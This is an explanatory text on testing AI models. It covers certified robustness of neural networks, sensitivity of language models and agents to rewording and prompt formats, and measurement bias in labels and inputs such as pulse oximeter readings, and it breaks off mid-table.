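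Linear bound propagation reduces the slack by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers, so that shared terms can cancel. In the two-unit network, the second ReLU never exceeds half its input plus 0.1 over the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Substituting that formula gives

score ≥ a − 2b + 0.3,

which is at least 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0. The bound has improved from −0.2 to 0, but the output is "yes" only if the score is above 0, so the proof still just fails.

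### Exact verification

The remaining slack comes from the second ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive. Splitting the problem into these two cases removes it:

- If a + b is at most 1.5, the second ReLU returns 0. The score is 2a − b − 1, which is at least 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.
- If a + b is more than 1.5, the second ReLU returns a + b − 1.5. The score simplifies to 2 − 3b, which is at least 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

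A verifier can use branch and bound to prove that an output is stable. It first computes bounds, over the whole perturbation set, on a score that stays positive as long as the output does not change. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the set in two, usually at an undecided ReLU (one whose input could be positive or negative), and computes tighter bounds for each part. It keeps splitting until it has proved that the score is positive in every part or found an input that changes the output. Given enough time, the method always reaches the right answer for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every ReLU is decided.

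With 300 undecided ReLUs, there could be up to 2^300 cases to check, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample can be checked with one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle that involves setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions.

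This is because a ReLU network can encode such a puzzle, with true as 1 and false as 0. The condition "p or q or r" then fails only if 1 − p − q − r is positive, so a ReLU can detect the failure. Other ReLUs can penalise values between 0 and 1. The resulting network has an input with a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can do that.

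Typical networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and often needs few splits. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of their proofs took days, and others never finished.

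### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a competition whose organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. Three verifiers answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with less than two minutes for each.

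The main track had 3,373 questions about networks ranging from roughly a hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
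| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers, a design also used in most language models, are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Some of the 18 questions about the ImageNet network allow only one pixel to change, so the perfect result doesn't show that the network is stable in general. These shares also aren't certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the questions about the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers, and it had removed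 the inputs that simple bounds could already certify.

Verifiers can themselves be faulty. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and another verifier had 955, partly because of a late programming error. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but its ten wrong answers on other tasks are a reason to doubt that perfect score. A program that always answered "stable" would have done equally well, because the proposers had removed nearly all inputs with adversarial examples.

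The organisers include puzzles with known answers to catch such faults, and they eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods, such as these verifiers, to assess the robustness of neural networks.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far need access to the inside of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a vote instead, and they need only the network's answers. Given an image, the procedure is as follows:

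1. Make many copies and add independent bell-curve noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the original network on all of the copies and count the classes it returns.
3. Return the most common class.

This vote is a new model, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it and not to the original network. Let p be the probability that the network returns the top class on a noisy copy, and q the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's output cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

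radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If all that is known is that p is at least 0.9, then q is at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the network that would lose the most votes from such a shift has a flat boundary at a right angle to it. If 90% of the cloud lies on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker has to move the image that far to bring the vote down to 50%. No other network with the same 90% loses votes faster, so the certificate holds regardless of the network's internal structure.

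Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 930 of 1,000 copies get the same class, p is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the sample may have been unrepresentative.

Proving a larger radius requires many more copies. Suppose that every copy gets the same class, σ is 0.5 and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Then 100 copies support a radius of 0.75, 10,000 support 1.60, and 100,000 support only 1.91. Each copy requires one run of the network, and the tester must repeat the procedure for every image.

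More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, the ordinary accuracy was 44% and the certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 256 brightness levels each.

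### Certified accuracy in 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results for networks built from layers with a slope of at most 1. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks whose developer trained them for verification and then checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table combines some of these results with one from 2019.

| Images | Permitted change | Kind of proof | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
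|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | Exact verification | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Exact verification | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 0.14 | Slope bound | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 0.42 | Slope bound | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean size 0.14 | Slope bound | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean size 1 | Slope bound | 41.0% | 22.4% |
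| ImageNet | Euclidean size 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

The leading CIFAR-10 models' accuracy under attack is far higher than the certified figures. When each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy is 75.3%, more than twice the certified figure. When the Euclidean size of the change is limited to 0.5, the best is 87.3%, compared with a certified 55.8% under a slightly smaller limit.

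Weak proofs do not explain the gap at 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images, so the certified network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. That network is less accurate than the leader and much less stable than the leader appears to be under attack, though nobody has proved the leader's stability. Developers train networks for narrow bounds to make proofs feasible, and networks trained this way have so far been worse classifiers.

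At 2/255, undecided images matter more. A wider version of the network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anything from 60.3% to 74.6%. The narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. These ranges overlap, so certified accuracy alone can't show which network is more stable.

Larger networks have improved the results from slope bounds. Hu and colleagues' network with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet for input changes of Euclidean size 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind that they list. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, a larger network trained only on the original images had lower certified accuracy at the two larger limits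 on input changes. The highest scores on CIFAR-10 required extra training images from an image generator.

Smoothing still had the higher ImageNet score in 2019, but it needs many runs per image and has a small chance of error. A certificate from a slope bound needs only one run and no sampling.

### Limits of certificates

A certificate for changes of Euclidean size 0.42 does not cover a rotated photograph or a foggy lens. It may also cover changes that should alter the output. Some proofs for handwritten digits still held after the image had changed so much that people read a different digit. Converting a proof from one distance measure to another weakens it considerably. In an image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.42 guarantees stability only when each of the values changes by at most about 2/255, because small changes to many values add up to a large Euclidean distance.

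Verifiers can handle more realistic changes if somebody describes them mathematically. One task in the 2026 competition concerned a camera that moves or turns indoors, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the task's 100 questions. But the movements were tiny, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

Proofs can also fail because of rounding. Most treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Rounding usually shifts a network's scores far less than this, but if a proof guarantees the top class a lead of only 0.00001, the computer running the network may still return a different class.

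The competition's organisers ran into this problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to be within the range, with no tolerance. They also stopped letting a counterexample overturn a rival's proof if the counterexample worked only with a small allowance for error in the scores. Some verifiers can include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third, can do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

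A stable output can still be wrong, so a model's mistakes can be certified too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this in an attack that searches for altered images that a smoothed classifier gets wrong. It measures the strength of each image by the radius within which the wrong class is certified. Testers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels. A clinic has no label for a new photograph, so it can't tell whether a certified output is correct.

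Most of these methods still cannot handle the largest models. Hu and colleagues designed their two-billion-parameter network for certification from the start, and they had to leave out attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different parts of an input, because it has no straightforward slope bound. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them undecided. Smoothing works with a network of any size, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of noisy copies.

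Text adds a difficulty because the proofs need a perturbation set that a verifier can handle. For the sentence task in the competition, the proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing these lists, and the verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the same class everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 disproved cases may include sentences for which no rewording changes the predicted class.

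## Language models and agents under rewording

A tester of image models can limit how much each pixel may change. Text has no equally useful measure of distance, because the number of changed characters is a poor guide to the change in meaning. Changing one letter turns "The patient is now bleeding" into "The patient is not bleeding". "Please cancel my booking" and "I no longer need the flight" have no words in common, but a customer who types either wants the same thing. Testers therefore usually define the perturbation set for text as the texts that have the same meaning, and somebody has to judge which ones do.

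### Judging sameness of meaning

If a question has an answer key, the key can help determine whether a change to the question is acceptable. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typing errors and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

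*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard for equivalent prompts, which must also keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Under this standard, "Answer in one word" and "explain your answer" would be different tasks.

Questions about opinions have no answer key, but models' consistency can be compared with people's. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They had GPT-5 rephrase each statement, corrected the results by hand, and asked 150 people in the United States to answer both versions. People's answers also sometimes changed between versions, so the researchers compared the models' consistency with the range they found among people. Most models were within that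 range on all three questionnaires.

The models did much worse when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which doesn't change the meaning. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a similar result from another group, in which GPT models reversed many of their choices in moral dilemmas when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

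### Prompt formats in 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a prompt, so they did not have to judge paraphrases. They wrote a grammar of plausible formats that varies the capitalisation of a heading such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around it, and the numbering of answer options.

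For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the spread is the accuracy under the best of ten randomly drawn prompt formats minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. For a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every test of a LLaMA-2 model, and the largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and extra training to follow instructions.

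The spread between the best and worst formats can only grow as a tester tries more of them, so testing only ten underestimates it. For GPT-3.5, the researchers searched 320 formats per task and used most of their test questions on the formats that looked best or worst. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

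*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a mathematical function and explains the effects of rewording with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in output by the function's slope times the change in input. A model receives text as lists of numbers, and these lists may be far apart for two prompts that people consider equivalent.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

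An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or changing a database. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a misread instruction can therefore affect every later step, and that most robustness studies of agents vary the system around the model rather than the user's wording.

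Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested both. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car making to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it keeps its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the instructions;
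- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures;
- safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how severe the consequences are.

Of the four dimensions, only robustness covers stability under changed inputs, and none covers measurement bias. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

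They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, calculations or reading files. They also used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, which simulates customer service. Other researchers had checked these tasks, and 24 others were left out because they had faulty answer keys or unclear instructions. They ran each task five times with the original instructions. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. In further runs, they injected faults into the tools or changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields.

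Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy under faults and changed formats, but some lost much more than others under rewording. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, while several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's airline tasks allow few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

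On the other dimensions, recent models broke fewer rules and their confidence better matched their success rates, but their outcomes still varied from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, and it improved more on tau-bench than on GAIA.

The good results under faults need some qualification. The researchers injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 20%, but in their published pseudocode the test program retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment followed that code, only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults, or about 2% of all calls, reached the agent as errors. A task with 20 calls would then have about a one-in-three chance of including any error.

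Rewording can make a task easier or change it. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its rewording mentions both France and Paris, which completes two steps of the task for the agent. In a sample from another rewording style, which the main results do not use, "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage.

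The study leaves out adversarial attacks, so its robustness scores are no evidence that an agent would withstand a search for harmful wordings.

### What the paraphrase score leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the score for rewording as

score = accuracy after rewording ÷ accuracy before, capped at 1.

Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks once in the original wording and once in a new one, with these results:

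| | Succeeds after rewording | Fails after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds before | 70 | 15 |
| Fails before | 15 | 0 |

The accuracy is 85% both times, so the score is a perfect 1, although 30 of the 100 outcomes changed. The 15 new successes don't help the 15 customers whose requests now fail. The scores for faults and changed formats use the same formula, so they can hide changes too.

The cap hides gains as well. If rewording raises accuracy from 75% to 90%, the score is 1, so readers would not suspect that the rewordings gave away part of the answer. Even when rewording does not affect an agent, chance pushes the ratio below 1 in some tests and above 1 in others. The cap reduces the values above 1 to 1 but leaves the lower values unchanged, so the average score is slightly too low.

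A per-task measure compares the outcomes for each task before averaging. By this measure, 30% of the outcomes in the example changed, and 15 of the 85 original successes (18%) were lost. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes one such published measure, PromptSensiScore, which quantifies for each question how much the answers to equivalent prompts disagree.

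Testers can also apply robust accuracy to text by counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds under every wording tried. Suppose two agents each score 80% under each of five wordings. If one always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks, its robust accuracy is 80%. If the other has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt, its expected robust accuracy is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 results in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompts, 45 percentage points below its best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports from the same experiments that even high-performing models scored much lower with their worst prompts, which were often hard to predict.

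### Subtracting run-to-run variation

An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all five attempts only 33% of the time, even if the wording never changed. Testers therefore need to measure how much the outcome varies when the prompt stays the same, so that they don't attribute this inconsistency to rewording. Lin explains that psychologists make a similar distinction between test-retest reliability, for repeats of one questionnaire, and parallel-forms reliability, for equivalent versions of it.

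Testers can stop a language model from choosing words at random by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable word. Rabanser and colleagues did this where they could, but the outcomes still varied. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of users' requests a server processes together and with how the work is scheduled. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The text then continues differently, and an agent may run a different search or call a different tool.

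The study ran reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with their default settings because users cannot set the temperature. On GAIA, the agents also had web access, and web pages may change between runs.

The study measures outcome consistency for each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed, and averages the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The averages were modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

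The same idea makes it possible to separate the effect of rewording. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in the original wording and q in the new one, and that runs are independent. Two runs disagree with probability

- 2p(1 − p) if both use the original wording;
- 2q(1 − q) if both use the new wording;
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if they use one each.

If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p under one wording and q under another, the disagreement rate between runs with different wordings exceeds the average rate between runs with the same wording by exactly (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, two runs disagree 18% of the time when both use the first wording and 48% when both use the second, for an average of 33%. Runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. The difference is 9 percentage points, which equals 0.3².

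In the example with 100 tasks, 30 outcomes changed. If repeated runs of the same wording also disagree on 30 tasks, there is no sign that rewording had any effect. If they disagree on 21, the remaining 9% corresponds to a typical shift of 30 percentage points in a task's chance of success. With so few tasks and runs, both figures are rough estimates.

The calculation requires at least two runs of each wording. Romanou and colleagues used only one, and they acknowledge that this makes their estimate of variation due to wording an upper bound. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), comparing outcomes on the same questions can remove much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

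*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeats reduces the variation from those sources but does not remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method.

### Whether crude scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without using any answer it writes. Others search the model's text for an exact string, so a correct answer can count as wrong if a reworded prompt leads the model to write "(1)" or a full sentence where the scorer expects "A".

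They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored answers by the usual rules where those existed, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

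The evidence suggests that this effect does not come from a lenient judge accepting nearly every answer. On MATH, where the scoring rules recognise equivalent formulas, the rules and the judge gave similarly stable results. A second judge model gave similar results on ARC-Challenge, and people who scored a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

This criticism applies to Sclar and colleagues' results, which rely mainly on option probabilities. When the researchers instead matched the model's written answer against the expected one, the spreads were even larger, which is what crude scoring would produce. Their 76-point spread is therefore poor evidence of how much the meaning of a model's answers changes.

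But Hua and colleagues' human check shows considerable instability on individual questions. People scored the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. These shares depend heavily on the number of templates. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of deviating from the usual result, about 27% of questions would have at least one deviation in 12 attempts. The study is strong evidence that average accuracy varies less than people had thought, but it does not show that individual answers are stable.

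Scoring might also explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used. Tau-bench compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so the agent's phrasing does not affect the score. GAIA requires the agent's answer to match a short correct answer exactly, apart from some formatting differences. A chatty question could lead to a chatty answer that the scorer rejects, even if the agent found the right information. The paraphrase scores alone are not enough to tell whether an answer was rejected for its phrasing or because the agent's search went wrong.

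Some sensitivity remains when models write out their answers. Jung and colleagues read the chosen option from each model's text, checked those readings by hand, and still found very low consistency when they reversed the options.

### Typing errors and newer models

Hua and colleagues tested reworded templates but not typing errors. Romanou and colleagues tested both and found that typing errors did more harm. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models they tested lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the average loss under the most harmful change of its kind.

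| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed average accuracy for any model except GPT-5, and this result supports Hua and colleagues on this point. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. They also asked each model for the letter of its answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers in the wrong format.

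Small losses can still affect which model looks best. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate, but its average loss under three kinds of typing and spacing errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variation in correctness that arises between versions of the same question. It is about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can have a high score even if few of its answers change. For example, a model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the other two correctly in half of the versions scores about 50%, because its correctness also varies little from question to question. A model that is always right on 40 questions, always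 wrong on 40 and right half the time on 20 scores only 20%, although ten times as many of its answers are unstable.

The newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The researchers describe the latest models' gains under paraphrase as generally modest. The study's score can hide changes on individual tasks, so even a perfect score would not show that these agents handle every rewording alike.

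## Measurement bias in inputs, labels and tests

A model's inputs, its training labels and the answers testers grade it against all depend on measurements. Systematic error in those measurements causes different problems in each place and is sometimes harmless.

### What counts as measurement bias

Take a person with true value x who belongs to group g. The measurement bias for that person is

b(x, g) = (average of very many readings) − x,

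and the random error of a single reading is whatever is left over. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call an equation that links readings to true values in this way a measurement error model, and they want people to test its assumptions before using the readings. A ruler's errors mostly average out. The heights that people give on dating websites don't. In research that Jacobs and Wallach cite, men and women both made themselves taller, and men did so more often and by more.

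The definition includes x and g because bias often differs between people. If everyone adds 2 cm, the differences between people are still correct. But if men add 2 cm and women add 1 cm, the average gap between men and women comes out 1 cm too large. Groups can also have the same bias but random errors of different sizes, which is a separate fault.

Yes-or-no labels need extra care, because an error can only turn a true "yes" into a "no" or a true "no" into a "yes". Suppose that 10% of moles are malignant and a tired doctor mislabels 5% of each kind, purely at random. The recorded share of malignant moles is then

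0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%.

The doctor mislabels benign and malignant moles at the same rate, but there are far more benign moles to mislabel. Labeling more moles will not reduce the 14%.

The word "bias" also refers to other problems, such as sampling bias, which concerns who is in the data. If the users of a dating website are younger and taller than the population, their average height is a poor estimate for the population even if every measurement is perfect. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, distinguish "target misalignment", where the recorded outcome differs from the intended one, from "population misalignment", where the data come from the wrong people. For example, a bank learns whether a loan was repaid only for the applicants it approved, so even flawless repayment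 records provide little information about the people it turned away.

Inductive bias is the set of preferences by which a learning method chooses among functions that fit the data equally well, such as a preference for straight lines. Every method needs some inductive bias to generalise. Unfairness is a judgement about how a decision treats people. Measurement bias that differs between groups is a common cause of unfairness, but a bank can also treat people unfairly using perfect data. A scale that reads 10 g heavy for every customer is biased without favouring one customer over another.

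### Offsets in the inputs

A constant offset in an input usually does no harm if it is there from the start. Suppose that the true relation is outcome = 3 + 2x and that an instrument reads 10 too high, so the reading r is x + 10. A developer who fits a line to the readings gets

outcome = −17 + 2r,

which is correct for everyone. The intercept has absorbed the offset, and nobody needs to know that it exists.

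Predictions become biased when the offset changes after training. At a second clinic whose instrument has no offset, every prediction from this model is 20 too low. Repairing the original instrument causes the same error, because the model was fitted to readings that included the offset. If an instrument has no offset during training but later drifts upwards by 1, every prediction rises by 2.

A single intercept also can't correct an offset that differs between groups. If two equally large groups have offsets of 0 and +1.5, the fit will correct both by about 0.75, which leaves one group too low and the other too high by that amount. A model that can tell the groups apart may learn a separate correction for each if the labels are right.

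### Random error that biases the fit

Random error in an input averages out of the mean, but not out of the slope of a fitted line.

Take inputs with a true variance of 4 and outcomes that rise by 2 for each unit of the input. The instrument adds independent random error with a variance of 1 and no bias at all. The fitted slope is the covariance of reading and outcome, divided by the variance of the reading. The error has nothing to do with the outcome, so the covariance stays at 2 × 4 = 8. But the variance of the readings grows from 4 to 5, and the slope comes out as

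8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 instead of 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

Statisticians call this attenuation. A million more examples would only make the developer more certain of 1.6.

For predictions from equally noisy readings, 1.6 is the best slope, because extreme readings are partly noise and the model should discount them. But a researcher who takes 1.6 as the true effect understates it by a fifth. A clinic that buys a better sensor also gets predictions that are too close to the average. For an exact reading of 5 above average, the model predicts an outcome 8 above average instead of 10.

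Noise in one input can also shift weight to another. For example, a second input z might have a variance of 1, a covariance of 1 with the true value of the first input, and no effect of its own on the outcome. The fitted weights are then 2 and 0 with exact readings of the first input, but 1.5 and 0.5 with the noisy readings. Similarly, a lending model with noisy income data could come to rely on postcodes, even if postcodes have no influence on repayment once income is known.

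Repetition does help here, because if the developer measures each input twice, the covariance between the two readings estimates the variance of the true values, 4. Dividing 4 by the total variance of 5 gives 0.8, and dividing the estimated slope of 1.6 by 0.8 recovers the true slope of 2.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines light of two wavelengths through it and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Doctors rely on the reading, and many models that warn when a patient is getting worse use it as an input. A laboratory instrument makes the reference measurement directly from a sample of arterial blood.

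In 2020 a team at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings of oxygen saturation with blood-sample measurements taken within ten minutes of them. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of the pairs from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

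These percentages matter to a doctor who sees a reassuring reading, but they don't isolate the device's bias. Hidden low oxygen is more common when the device reads too high, and also when its random error is larger or more patients have low oxygen to begin with. Suppose an unbiased device has an error variance of 4 in two groups of patients. True saturation also has a variance of 4 within each group, but it averages 96% in one and 94% in the other. Among patients with a reading of 94%, the true average is 95% in the healthier group and 94% in the sicker one, even though the device is equally accurate in both.

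Later studies report bias and spread separately. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that readings were on average 3.5 percentage points too high for White children and 4.3 for Black children, with a spread of 5.0 points in both groups. (Up to nine minutes passed between the two measurements, so part of the spread may be real change in the patients.) *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 151,070 patients in which the bias also differed by 0.8 points (+0.6 for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients), but the spread differed too (9.1 points and 6.3). *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found both greater bias and worse precision among Black patients in US veterans' hospitals.

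All of these studies use race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly, with an instrument held against the back of the hand. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home, and collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 participants on ventilators in 24 intensive care units.

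At the same true saturation, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This sounds negligible. But the home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below, and among measurements with a true saturation of 92% or less, the oximeters missed far more on dark skin:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
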